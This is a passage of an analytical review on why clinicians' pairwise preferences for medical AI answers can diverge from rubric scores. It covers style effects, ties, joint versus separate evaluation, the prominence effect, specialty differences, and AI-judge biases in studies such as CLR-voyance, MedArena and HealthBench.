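The team calls accuracy and harmlessness the "true safety signal" and length, clarity and completeness the "surface signal", and concludes that surface features explain slightly more of the votes (75% against 73%). This small gap depends on how the team grouped the features. Clinicians scored clarity and completeness as criteria, just as they scored accuracy. An incomplete answer can also be unsafe, for example if it omits a dangerous drug interaction, and MOOVE's definition of a −1 score includes omitting key constraints. If the team had put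 completeness in the safety group, that group might have predicted the votes better.

Length is the only one of the three "surface" features measured without a clinician's opinion. The paper doesn't report how well length alone predicts votes, so the regressions can't show how many votes depended on superficial features.

The two main groups also overlap heavily, so most of what one predicts, the other predicts too. Their separate pseudo-R² values add up to 1.139, but using all the features gives only 0.731. Adding the other features to accuracy and harmlessness raises pseudo-R² by 0.180, and adding the others to length, clarity and completeness raises it by 0.143. The paper's breakdown into 48.3% safety and 51.6% surface hides this overlap because it divides each group's separate value by the sum of the two.

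Some of the overlap may exist because good answers tend to be accurate, complete and clear together, and some may come from the halo effect. Even the full regression predicts some votes poorly, possibly because the rubric omits some qualities or the votes are inconsistent.

Answers that refused or escalated were rare, so they couldn't explain many votes even if clinicians strongly liked or disliked them. The near-zero result for these answers therefore doesn't show that clinicians are indifferent to caution.

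When Elhassan and colleagues repeated the analysis within specialties, the surface group came out ahead in all six groups of clinicians they list. They conclude that medical expertise doesn't protect against being won over by fluent writing. But the study didn't compare experts with non-experts, and the specialty results depend on the same disputed grouping.

Answer length provides more direct, though still uncertain, evidence. Clinicians tended to choose the longer answer, and longer answers received failing harmlessness scores in 49.7% of ratings, compared with 22.6% for shorter ones. A hard case can make both answers long and unsafe, so these figures don't show that clinicians chose unsafe answers because they were longer.

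The relationship between preference and accuracy also changed with length. Among shorter answers, models that clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Among longer answers, the correlation was 0.01. This pattern would be expected if errors are harder to notice in long answers. But with only about twelve models, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.07 to 0.88 and −0.57 to 0.58, so the difference could be due to chance.

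### Formatting and stated reasons on MedArena

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of style by adding it to MedArena's Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c₁x₁ + … + c₅x₅)))

As before, *a* and *b* are the models' strengths. Each *x* is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and each *c* measures how strongly that feature is associated with votes. The features were length, headers, lists, bold text and citations.

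The adjustment barely changed the order of the models, and ratings before and after it had a correlation of 0.96. This is evidence that formatting doesn't determine which models clinicians prefer, though style may still have affected their votes. In the paper's full ratings table, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 257 points before the adjustment and 161 after it. Style was associated with more than a third of the original gap, although both ratings have wide margins of error.

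Clinicians tended to prefer answers with more bold text and fewer lists. Bold text was the strongest feature, with a coefficient of 0.631 (95% interval 0.297 to 1.008). If two models are equally strong, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other has about a 65% chance of winning. The coefficient for lists was −0.399, so one standard deviation more lists lowers the chance from 50% to about 40%.

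Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. But length wasn't significant in the full model (coefficient 0.118, interval −0.073 to 0.322), and Wu and colleagues conclude that it doesn't contribute meaningfully once they control for other factors. A modest effect remains possible, because at the top of that interval a longer answer would have about a 58% chance of winning.

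A more basic limitation of statistical control is that it can confuse style with content. If a model makes its answers clearer by bolding the most important warning, adjusting for bold text removes some of the credit it deserves. The adjustment also misses any advantage a model gains from a confident tone, because none of the five features measures tone. An experiment that rewrites the same answer in different styles would avoid this confusion.

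Clinicians mostly cited substance when explaining their preferences. Of their 153 comments, about a third cited depth and detail, about a fifth cited accuracy and clinical validity, and around 10% mentioned references or up-to-date guidelines. Others praised presentation, and one said that a model "breaks out the information more clearly". One commenter, however, found an answer "unwieldy" and asked for something brief.

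The reasons varied with the task. Depth and detail accounted for 75% of the reasons given for clinical documentation and practical questions, while presentation and clarity accounted for 60% for patient communication. A letter to a patient needs clear wording, so those votes don't seem superficial.

Most of these reasons match criteria that rubrics already use, such as completeness, accuracy and clarity. They give little support to the idea that clinicians usually respond to something no rubric could describe. But clinicians explained fewer than one vote in ten, and people can't always tell what influenced them. A doctor who praises an answer's depth may partly be responding to its length. Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive but incorrect answers could win too many votes.

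### Structured answers and AI judges

When software scores outputs against a rubric, its ranking may be the reverse of the experts' because of bias in the software rather than the criteria. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* tested this on summaries of 758 documents about machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. The researchers compared a single-prompt baseline with a structured process that told the model to identify hidden assumptions, look for what was missing, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions.

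Claude Opus 4.6 judges scored the structured version 15.6% to 32.0% higher, and judges based on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also favoured it. Of four experts who didn't know which version was which, two preferred the baseline because it was more concrete and factually disciplined, one preferred the structured version for its depth of inference, and one saw no meaningful difference.

The AI judges gave the structured version its highest marks for making assumptions explicit. The experts who preferred the baseline thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. They wanted to learn something new, and an AI judge may lack information about what a specialist already takes for granted. The rubric may therefore have omitted novelty to the reader, which is hard to include in a general rubric because it depends on who is reading.

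When the researchers removed the rubric and simply asked which version was better, the AI judges still chose the structured one 96.2% of the time. The researchers take this as confirmation that the judges themselves are biased. The result rules out the rubric as the only cause, but calling the preference a bias assumes that the experts who disagreed were right. Four experts across three fields can't establish that, particularly when one of them agreed with the AI judges.

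Fiction provides a similar contrast. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that a panel of AI judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, while human readers preferred them 58.0% of the time. All five judge configurations favoured the reasoning model, but three of them used Llama 3.1 70B, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People and AI judges favoured the same model, but the AI judges greatly exaggerated its lead. If scores on a clinical rubric were similarly exaggerated, a small advantage on one criterion could give the answer that experts like less a higher overall score.

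## How forced choice changes the judgement

Rubric scores can disagree with experts' votes even when the rubric covers everything the experts care about, because choosing between two answers is a different task from scoring them. A vote contains less information than a pair of scores, and comparing answers can change which qualities an expert notices.

### Losing the size of a difference

As an earlier example showed, a model can win most of the votes and still have the lower average if it loses by more than it wins. Suppose model A's answer is better than model B's by 0.2 points in seven cases and worse by 1.0 point in three. A wins 70% of the votes, but its average score is 0.16 points lower:

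(7 × 0.2 − 3 × 1.0) / 10 = −0.16

More generally, suppose A wins a share p of the comparisons by an average of g points and loses the rest by an average of h points. B has the higher average score whenever h/g is greater than p/(1 − p). If A wins 70% of the comparisons, B has the higher average when A's average losing margin is more than 2.3 times its average winning margin, and here it is five times. When the vote is closer, a smaller imbalance is enough. ChatGPT won 57.6% of the psychiatrists' votes against MIND, so MIND could have the higher average if its winning margins were 1.4 times as large as ChatGPT's, even if every vote matched that psychiatrist's scores.

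Bradley–Terry scores don't recover how strongly judges preferred one output over another. A model that narrowly wins 70% of its comparisons gets the same lead as one that wins 70% by a wide margin.

If A's three losses are dangerous errors and its seven wins are slightly clearer wording, the average score is the better guide. But score differences also depend on how each rater uses the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists rated Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. Some of this spread may come from the paintings, because each specialist judged only one of three categories. Still, a rater who often gives 1s and 5s influences an average more than a cautious rater does, whereas their votes count equally.

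### Near-ties

A forced choice makes experts pick a winner even when they see no difference. If they pick at random in those cases, the win rate moves towards 50%. Suppose an expert finds A better in 40% of pairs, finds B better in 20%, and can't separate the rest. A gets 60% of the forced votes. If the expert could declare ties and the analyst dropped them, A would get 67%. Random picks shrink A's lead but don't usually reverse it.

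When experts must choose a winner, breaking ties the same way each time can reverse the result. Suppose B's answer is better in 35% of pairs and A's is better in 25%, by similar margins, and the other 40% are ties. If the experts break ties by choosing the better formatted answer, and that is always A's, then A wins 65% of the votes, even though B has the higher average on a rubric that doesn't score formatting.

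People declare ties fairly often when they are allowed to. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes. In a tenth of these pairs, the rate was about 23% or more. In two of the studies described earlier, clinicians called 11% of emergency department summaries and about 14% of AI scribe notes equal to the physician's version. Ties on Chatbot Arena were most common between closely matched models, where reversals are also most likely.

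An AI judge that rarely calls ties can agree with people on more clear winners but also contradict them more often. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared human votes with two automated methods, one that checked each answer for a list of relevant facts and one that asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of the comparisons ties. It agreed with people on 436 more clear winners than the fact-list method did, but it also picked the opposite winner 285 more times. So only about 60% of its additional decisive verdicts matched the human choice, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The two methods differ in other ways, so avoiding ties may not fully explain this result.

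Offering a tie option creates its own difficulties because experts use it differently. When Zhao and colleagues let the painting specialists declare ties, individual specialists did so at rates from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, one clinician wanted to drop the "Neutral" option because graders rarely chose it. Others wanted to keep it, particularly for cases that needed a more senior grader. For them, "Neutral" could express uncertainty as well as equal quality.

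A tie option does not give a small study the power to separate similar models either. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* tested whether dropping ties, splitting them equally or counting them all against one model made a difference. With each method, separating closely matched models would still take thousands of judgements.

### Picking the best of several

When experts pick the best of several answers, only first choices count. Suppose model B scores 4 on each of ten cases. Models A and C each score 5 on five cases and 2 on the other five, with A scoring 5 where C scores 2. B has the highest average, 4.0 against 3.5, but no expert picks it. In head-to-head votes, B would win half its comparisons with each rival. The heart failure study, in which DeepSeek had the fourth-highest mean score but the fewest first choices, may be a milder case of this.

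*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among AI judges. Eight language models answered 620 questions from physicians, then scored and ranked all the answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a better average rank than GPT-5.6 Sol (3.92 against 4.30, where 1 is best) and a slightly higher average rubric score. Yet the judges ranked Flash first only 1.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for Sol.

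Ansari and colleagues suggest that Flash was consistently good while Sol varied more. Another possible reason is that Sol was one of the judges. It made an eighth of the judgements and ranked its own answers above 89.5% of the competing ones, so its own judgements could account for much of its 8.3%.

The other answers shown can also affect which one wins. Simonson and Tversky proposed in 1992 that consumers find an option more attractive when it lies between two extremes. If clinicians behave the same way, a medium-length answer would benefit from appearing beside a very short one and a very long one. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) checked Llama 3 judges for this kind of influence by showing them answers A, B and C, then A, B and D. If a judge's preference between A and B flips, the third answer has affected the result.

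Asking for the worst answer as well as the best, as Shah and colleagues did with Hyperscribe, recovers some of the information lost when judges pick only the best. In the ten-case example, A and C would each get five "best" votes and five "worst" votes, while B would get none. Subtracting "worst" votes from "best" votes would then put B level with A and C instead of last.

### Seeing answers together or alone

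Psychologists distinguish *joint evaluation*, in which people see the options side by side, from *separate evaluation*, in which they see one at a time. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed that this difference alone can reverse a preference. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw both dictionaries and others saw only one. Read the Sequences, a website that hosts Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, gives the average offers:

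| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover |
| Average offer when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average offer when seen together | $19 | $27 |

The difference between the two groups who saw only one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1). The change between seeing the dictionaries alone and seeing them together was much clearer (p < 0.001).

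Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. A student who sees one dictionary knows that a torn cover is a defect but has little idea whether 10,000 entries is a lot. A student who sees both dictionaries can tell that one has twice as many entries, so the number of entries affects the judgement more.

Hsee tested this explanation by making the difficult quality, sound distortion, easier to judge. In an experiment with 202 students, one CD player had less distortion and the other held more discs. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both players offered more for the low-distortion one ($228 against $204), while students who saw only one player offered more if it was the one that held more discs ($256 against $212). When Hsee told other groups the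 best and worst distortion levels on the market, students offered more for the low-distortion player whether they saw it alone or beside the other.

A later replication supports the shift but not always a full reversal. In another of Hsee's experiments, students set salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and the other with more relevant experience. *Choice Bracketing revisited* repeated the experiment and found a clear difference in salary when people saw only one candidate (standardised difference 0.47, 95% interval 0.30 to 0.63). The difference almost disappeared when people saw both (0.05, −0.12 to 0.21).

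Hsee's account predicts that clinicians who compare answers will give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge from a single answer. Completeness is a likely example. A physician reading one discharge summary may not notice that it omits a pending test result, but the omission becomes obvious if a second summary includes it. By contrast, a physician can recognise a tenfold overdose without seeing another answer.

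The effect may be smaller for clinicians than for the students in Hsee's studies. Hsee and colleagues stress that how easy a quality is to judge depends on what the evaluator knows. A specialist who knows what a complete answer should contain has less need to compare it with another.

Joint evaluation doesn't require a choice. Hsee's students named a price in every condition, and only the number of options they saw changed. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* found that people's preferences between gambles depended on whether they saw the gambles together or separately, both when choosing and when pricing. So clinicians who use a rubric to score two answers side by side are also doing joint evaluation.

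Clinical studies use both joint and separate evaluation. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care, participants saw three responses to each question together and rated them. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, a study of communication about rare diseases, the survey software prevented physicians from directly comparing answers to the same question. A rater may still remember an earlier answer, and Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum.

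Hsee's effect can therefore explain a reversal only if the experts saw the answers side by side when they voted but scored each one separately. It may also have contributed to the conflict between the two OpenEvidence studies, since only the physicians in Feng et al. compared answers directly.

### Extra weight for the most important criterion

Even when people see both options throughout, the type of task can change how they weigh criteria. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compared choice with *matching*, in which a person sees two options with one value missing and fills in the value that would make them equally attractive. People's choices favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often than their matching answers did. This is called the *prominence effect*.

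*Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis* describes two public programmes, a cheaper one and one that cost £55 million but saved more lives. In the control group, 47.1% of those who had to choose picked the expensive programme. But 98% of those who did the matching task thought £55 million was too much, which implies that nearly all of them would prefer the cheaper programme at that price.

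The prominence effect seems to extend to scores, although scoring an answer isn't the same as matching. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that ratings gave the most important attribute less weight than choices did, but more than matching did. Judgements of how strongly people preferred an option behaved like choices. Asking clinicians whether an answer is "slightly better" or "much better" would recover the size of the difference, but it therefore probably wouldn't remove the prominence effect.

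This may be because choosing requires people to tell the options apart, and the most important attribute gives them an easy way to do it. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that this attribute carries more weight in any task whose goal is to separate options than in one whose goal is to make them equal. If so, clinicians don't have fixed criterion weights that an analyst could estimate from their votes and apply to their scores.

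The prominence effect predicts that clinicians' votes will follow the criterion they consider most important more closely than an equally weighted rubric average does. That criterion is plausibly accuracy, since clinicians who reordered rubric criteria in *CLR-voyance* put accuracy and completeness at the top in 49 of 50 sampled cases.

The psychiatrists' votes fit this prediction if accuracy mattered most to them. They preferred ChatGPT, which scored higher on accuracy, to MIND, which was more complete. The AI scribe result fits less well, because reviewers leaned towards the AI notes, which were more thorough but less accurate. It looks more like Hsee's effect, if reviewers could see the difference in thoroughness more easily when comparing the notes than when scoring them. Both explanations came after the results, when it's easy to find one that fits.

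### Order and halo effects

An expert who has just chosen an answer may score it generously to match. Likewise, a physician who has just scored answers on five criteria may choose the one with the higher total instead of judging afresh. Both orders make votes and scores agree more, so studies that collect both in one sitting probably underestimate how often they would disagree if collected separately.

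Researchers sometimes encourage this consistency. Shah and colleagues had clinicians write rubrics to fit their earlier picks. In *CLR-voyance*, clinicians compared the models' outputs side by side, then edited the scoring criteria and used them to grade one model's answers. A rubric made this way may reflect what clinicians want, but it can't serve as an independent check on their preferences.

Hsee used a choice-first order in two experiments, including the one with the CD players. Students who saw both products said which one they would pay more for before giving a price for each. Only four contradicted themselves in the CD player experiment, and Hsee excluded them. An AI study that excluded such contradictory answers would remove the reversals it was meant to detect.

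The halo effect can bring the vote and the scores closer together, whichever comes first, because a good general impression can both win the vote and raise the scores. Scoring each criterion separately might reduce the effect, but tests with AI judges give little reason to expect much from it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) had twelve AI judges assess several criteria either together or in separate requests, and measured their accuracy with macro-F1, which gives each possible label equal weight. Separate requests lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points when the judges gave only their verdicts, and by 3.0 points when they also explained them. However, macro-F1 doesn't measure the halo effect directly, and people may benefit more from separating the criteria than AI judges do.

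### AI judges with and without criteria

Ansari and colleagues tested whether a list of criteria changes an AI judge's overall ranking. In the main condition, each of the eight judges scored all eight answers to a question on five criteria adapted from Feng and colleagues, then ranked the answers by overall clinical judgement. The ranking didn't have to follow the scores and could not include ties. For 100 of the questions, the judges also ranked the same answers on overall quality without seeing the criteria.

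The two rankings agreed on the better answer in 91.5% of pairs and on the top answer in 87.1% of cases, but the full order was identical in only 16.1% of cases. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so 91.5% agreement still leaves an average of more than two pairs in a different order.

Some of the pairs were also easy to judge. Two Qwen models ranked far below the other six, and 12 of the 28 pairs compared a Qwen answer with one from a stronger model. If the judges always agreed on those 12, their agreement on the other 16 would be about 85%.

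This test compared two overall rankings, so it doesn't show how often the rankings contradicted the rubric averages. It suggests that scoring criteria first had only a modest effect on which answers AI judges preferred. There are several reasons why clinicians might behave differently:

- An AI judge may apply much the same standards whether or not the prompt lists them. A busy clinician may overlook source quality or completeness until a form asks about it.
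- The AI judges were biased in both conditions. They ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than other judges did in the main condition and 1.26 places higher without criteria. A bias that affects both rankings equally makes them agree more.
- Ansari and colleagues had not finished their blinded physician review, so they could not say how closely either ranking matched expert opinion.

### Experts who compared and scored the same paintings

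Zhao and colleagues' painting study compares the two formats more directly, because the same experts used both on the same works. In each of three panels, five specialists scored 50 paintings for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They rested for two days, then compared 612 pairs of paintings on the same five qualities. The comparisons allowed ties, so they weren't forced choices.

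The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Zhao and colleagues also worked out which painting in each of the 612 pairs each expert's scores favoured. Kappa, another measure of agreement, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the choices implied by the scores. The advantage of comparison tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

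Comparisons took about 108 hours in total, against about 7 for scoring. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's comparison ranking. Three experts' scores took about an hour and a half altogether and correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's score ranking. A team with a fixed budget might therefore get a steadier ranking by paying more experts to score. Scores also show whether a painting is good or merely better than its rival. Zhao and colleagues combined scores and comparisons.

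When the experts saw the same pair again, they gave the same verdict between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time, depending on the expert. If clinicians are similarly inconsistent, some votes will contradict scores only because the clinician would have voted differently on seeing the pair again. Zhao and colleagues also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which the same people's ratings and rankings disagreed on a substantial share of items.

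The agreement results may not apply to medicine. All the experts scored the paintings before comparing them, so they already knew the paintings when the comparisons began. The radiologists described earlier showed the opposite pattern, agreeing much more on conciseness scores than on which impression they preferred. Experts may also agree on a comparison because they all respond to the same superficial feature.

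### The missing experiment with clinicians

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to different formats for judging the same AI answers. The closest evidence is feedback from the graders in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, who found it hard to compare AI and human replies directly because neither was necessarily wrong and they "just had different focal points". These graders also knew which replies came from the AI and asked for blinding in later rounds, so their difficulty may have had as much to do with knowing the source as with the format.

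An experiment could separate most of the effects by randomly assigning clinicians to one of four formats: forced choice, choice with a tie option, scoring both answers side by side, or scoring one answer at a time. Comparing the two choice groups would show the effect of allowing ties, and comparing the two scoring groups would show the effect of seeing the answers together. Comparing the tie-option group with the side-by-side scoring group would show the effect of choosing instead of scoring. Each clinician would use only one format, so an earlier vote could not influence the scores.

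## How specialty and setting change the verdict

Expert votes and rubric scores can favor different answers simply because they come from different experts. Suppose surgeons prefer answer A and score it higher, 4.4 to 4.0, while family physicians prefer answer B and score it higher, 4.3 to 3.9. A study that takes its votes from the surgeons and its scores from the family physicians will find that experts prefer A but B has the higher rubric average, even though every physician was consistent. Yan and colleagues found such a difference between groups in their bowel disease study, where specialists and patients disagreed about which answers were more accurate.

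A single group of experts can also produce a reversal if its priorities differ from those of the rubric's author. Specialty could explain the MIND and AI scribe reversals only in this way, because the same experts supplied both the votes and the scores.

### Two surgeons and two family physicians

CLR-voyance is a language model that suggests next steps in the care of hospital patients. To test it, its developers cut real hospital records at a random point in each patient's stay and gave the model only the earlier part. A second language model, given the whole record, wrote questions about what to do next and a rubric for each question that drew on what the care team did. An AI judge then marked the answers. On 7,927 admissions, CLR-voyance scored 84.91% and GPT-5 scored 77.83%, according to the *CLR-voyance* paper.

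CLR-voyance scored well above GPT-5 on completeness (81% against 60%) and accuracy (81% against 70%), but slightly below it on communication (90% against 94%). Its answers were also longer, at about 8,300 characters against 3,000. The developers attribute the length to training, which rewarded the model for meeting the same kind of rubric that later graded it, and so taught it to list many clinical steps. GPT-5 had no such training, which may explain part of its deficit.

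Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family physicians then compared CLR-voyance's answers with those of three other models, without knowing which model had written each answer. They could declare ties but rarely did.

| CLR-voyance compared with | Surgeons preferred CLR-voyance (95% interval) | Family physicians preferred CLR-voyance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% (78–91%) | 48.0% (41–55%) |
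| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model | 94.2% (88–97%) | 82.2% (76–87%) |
| Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from | 89.5% (82–94%) | 62.7% (56–69%) |

The surgeons' votes match the rubric result. The family physicians' votes show no sign of CLR-voyance's lead on the rubric, but they don't clearly reverse it, because their interval for GPT-5 includes an even split.

The two groups gave different reasons. One surgeon wanted exhaustive answers because "missing something is medical negligence" and a doctor can choose from a complete list. One family physician complained that the main point often came several paragraphs in. This physician thought ordering every possible test was unwise "due to resource constraint", and wanted answers to highlight the crucial tests and list the others as optional.

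These reasons depend on both a doctor's specialty and workplace. The rubrics drew on what each patient's own hospital did. A physician with less access to scans might reasonably want a shorter list, while a surgeon who worries about being sued for a missed diagnosis might want a longer one.

The surgeons may also have judged quickly. Their median decision times were 13 and 18 seconds, compared with 36 and 55 seconds for the family physicians. A CLR-voyance answer and a GPT-5 answer together total about 11,000 characters, which take several minutes to read. Raters saw each CLR-voyance answer in three comparisons, so they didn't need to reread it every time, but 13 seconds is still very short, enough to see that an answer is thorough but not to check whether it is right.

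### What the clinicians' own scores add

Both groups also reviewed the rubrics and used them to grade CLR-voyance's answers. The table shows how often they judged that an answer met a criterion.

| Type of criterion | Surgeons | Family physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.6% | 75.8% |
| Completeness | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Awareness of context | 58.9% | 72.0% |
| Communication | 91.3% | 67.0% |
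| Following instructions | 84.3% | 76.5% |
| Average of the five | 71.4% | 73.2% |

The surgeons preferred the model far more often than the other group did, but gave it slightly lower marks on average. These results don't contradict each other, because neither group graded GPT-5's answers, and the surgeons might have given those even lower marks. The groups also graded different cases with different rubrics.

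The family physicians accepted 94.0% of the rubric criteria, reworded none and added none, though they might have been expected to make changes if they disagreed with the rubrics' priorities. The surgeons, whose votes matched the rubric result, rejected 16.9% of the criteria. One surgeon made all 30 additions, including several that called for a physical examination first.

A possible explanation is that clinicians couldn't change how many points a criterion carried. A family physician might accept that each test on a list was relevant but think the rubric gave too much credit for listing them all. But the physicians didn't add a criterion for brevity, although they could have.

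### Specialty or individual taste

The two family physicians' individual votes suggest that the 48.0% figure reflects opposing preferences rather than indifference between CLR-voyance and GPT-5. They both judged 97 of the same pairs and chose opposite winners in 69 of them (71%). Indifferent physicians would disagree about half the time, and physicians who shared a preference would disagree less often.

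The two family physicians most likely had opposite preferences. If they voted independently, the counts would fit one choosing CLR-voyance about 80% of the time and the other about 13%. One would then have voted much like the surgeons, and the 48.0% figure would describe neither family physician. The published rates for each rater don't show this split because they cover only pairs on which both raters agreed.

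The written comments are similarly lopsided. One of the two family physicians wrote most of the study's comments, and the other wrote only one. So the objection to exhaustive answers is largely one person's opinion and can't be taken as the view of family medicine.

The surgeons also judged answers about different patients. Their cases came from patients whose records mentioned spine or orthopaedic problems, while the family physicians' cases came from patients whose records mentioned obesity or related terms. Only about five of the 101 patients were in both sets, so CLR-voyance might have given better answers about spine problems.

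AI judges provide some evidence against that explanation. Five of them compared the two models' answers on spine cases where both surgeons had preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5. The judge most favourable to CLR-voyance chose its answer in 41% of these pairs, and GPT-5, acting as a judge, always chose its own. So it wasn't obvious to every reader that CLR-voyance's answers on the spine cases were better. But AI judges have biases too, so this doesn't rule out a difference between the cases.

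Some of the family physician's complaints were also about factual errors rather than taste. In 14 cases, the model described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack when the patient was, for example, a woman in her seventies. *CLR-voyance* rejects the idea that one group was right and the other wrong. That is reasonable for a disagreement about length, but an answer about the wrong patient is a mistake in any specialty. One of the surgeons also noticed that the model had given a 91-year-old's age as 45.

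### Cardiologists and non-specialists on the same answers

In the cardiac amyloidosis study, non-specialists and cardiologists judged the same pairs of answers, so the cases couldn't explain a difference between the groups. In forced choices, AmyloGPT won almost the same share of votes from each group, 81.1% from non-specialists and 83.6% from cardiologists. Fujiki and colleagues report overlapping 95% intervals for the two figures (78.1–83.8% and 78.6–88.6%).

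The two groups rated different criteria. The non-specialists, who had also written the questions, rated how well each answer addressed the question (median 5 for AmyloGPT, 4 for the cardiologists' answers) and how useful it was in practice (4 against 3). The cardiologists also rated AmyloGPT higher on every criterion. Both groups' votes favoured AmyloGPT too, so combining one group's votes with the other's ratings would have produced the same winner.

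Because no criterion appeared on both forms, the study can't show whether non-specialists would have rated accuracy the same way the cardiologists did. But it does show that physicians within a group can differ widely. The groups' average preferences differed by 2.5 percentage points, while the most and least favourable non-specialists were 66 points apart. The three cardiologists ranged only from 83.1% to 84.5%.

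This is also a weak test of whether specialty affects preference, because AmyloGPT led on every criterion, so evaluators with different priorities would still choose it. Both groups may have responded partly to format, since 60 of AmyloGPT's 71 answers contained a bulleted or numbered list, compared with 3 of the cardiologists' answers.

### Physician disagreement on HealthBench

HealthBench offers evidence from many more physicians, although they judged whether a response met a criterion and did not choose between answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged each pairing of response and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of pairings. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and the two rates together imply a kappa of just under 0.4.

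To see where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas treated each judgement as a sum:

judgement = overall mean + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

The physician effect is positive for physicians who tend to mark criteria as met and negative for stricter ones. The criterion effect is positive for criteria that responses usually meet, and the residual is whatever remains.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
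|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that some physicians were consistently slightly more lenient than others. They could still have had different priorities. Suppose a surgeon is lenient about communication and strict about accuracy, while a family physician is the opposite. Their overall leniency could be identical, and the physician effect would not capture the difference. The clinicians in the CLR-voyance study differed in a similar way.

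Borgohain and Mariathas also tried a version that let each physician be stricter on some criteria than others. This extra term accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8% of the total. Differences in priorities may therefore matter more than differences in leniency, though the analysis doesn't show how much of that 8% is related to specialty.

Only part of the large residual is disagreement between physicians. The formula has no term for differences between responses, so when one response meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference goes into the residual even if every physician recognises it. With physicians disagreeing on 22.5% of cases, disagreement within cases can account for only about 60% of the total variance. Some of that disagreement may be inconsistency, where a physician would judge the same case differently on another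 day. No physician judged a case twice, so the data can't separate inconsistency from lasting differences of opinion.

### The specialty of the case and of the rater

Borgohain and Mariathas compared 26 specialties, using a language model to assign each conversation to one. Disagreement was 20.8% for family medicine, 24.1% for emergency medicine and 25.0% for ophthalmology. Vascular surgery had the highest rate, at 31.8%, but only 44 cases.

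In an overall test, disagreement rates differed between specialties by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But after correction for multiple testing, none of the 300 pairwise comparisons was significant. (Twenty-six specialties would give 325 pairs, so the comparison seems to have left out one specialty.) Physicians therefore disagree slightly more on some topics than others, but no specialty clearly stands out. It is hard to tell from this whether an ophthalmologist and a family physician would judge the same answer differently.

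The dataset doesn't include the physicians' own specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas guessed each one from the kind of case the physician judged most often, which made up only 42% of a physician's cases on average. They found no sign that working within the guessed specialty changed the rate of disagreement (p = 0.40), but they warn that the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians judged 38.2% of answers about pathology to be harmful or inaccurate, but almost none about general surgery. This shows which topics the models handled badly; the study did not compare pathologists with surgeons as judges. Ansari and colleagues found that an AI judge's tendency to favour its own answers depended much more on which model was judging than on the specialty of the question. Specialty accounted for 5.7% of the variation, which was not statistically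 significant (p = 0.19).

HealthBench provides evidence that missing information about the patient or setting causes disagreement. A separate group of physicians labelled some of its conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked details that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence itself was uncertain.

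One explanation is that physicians fill gaps in the question with assumptions from their own practice. If a question doesn't say whether the patient can get a scan that day, a hospital surgeon may assume they can, while a rural family physician may not. They could then reasonably disagree about an answer that recommends a scan. But this can explain only a small part of the disagreement, because the uncertainty labels accounted for about 3% of the variation between cases.

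### Comparisons with the public and across regions

Physicians also disagree often when they choose between two answers. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians independently chose the better answer to each of 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots. They were unanimous on 55.2% of questions and split two to one on the rest, so pairs of physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random, pairs would have agreed 50% of the time and all three would have agreed on 25% of questions.

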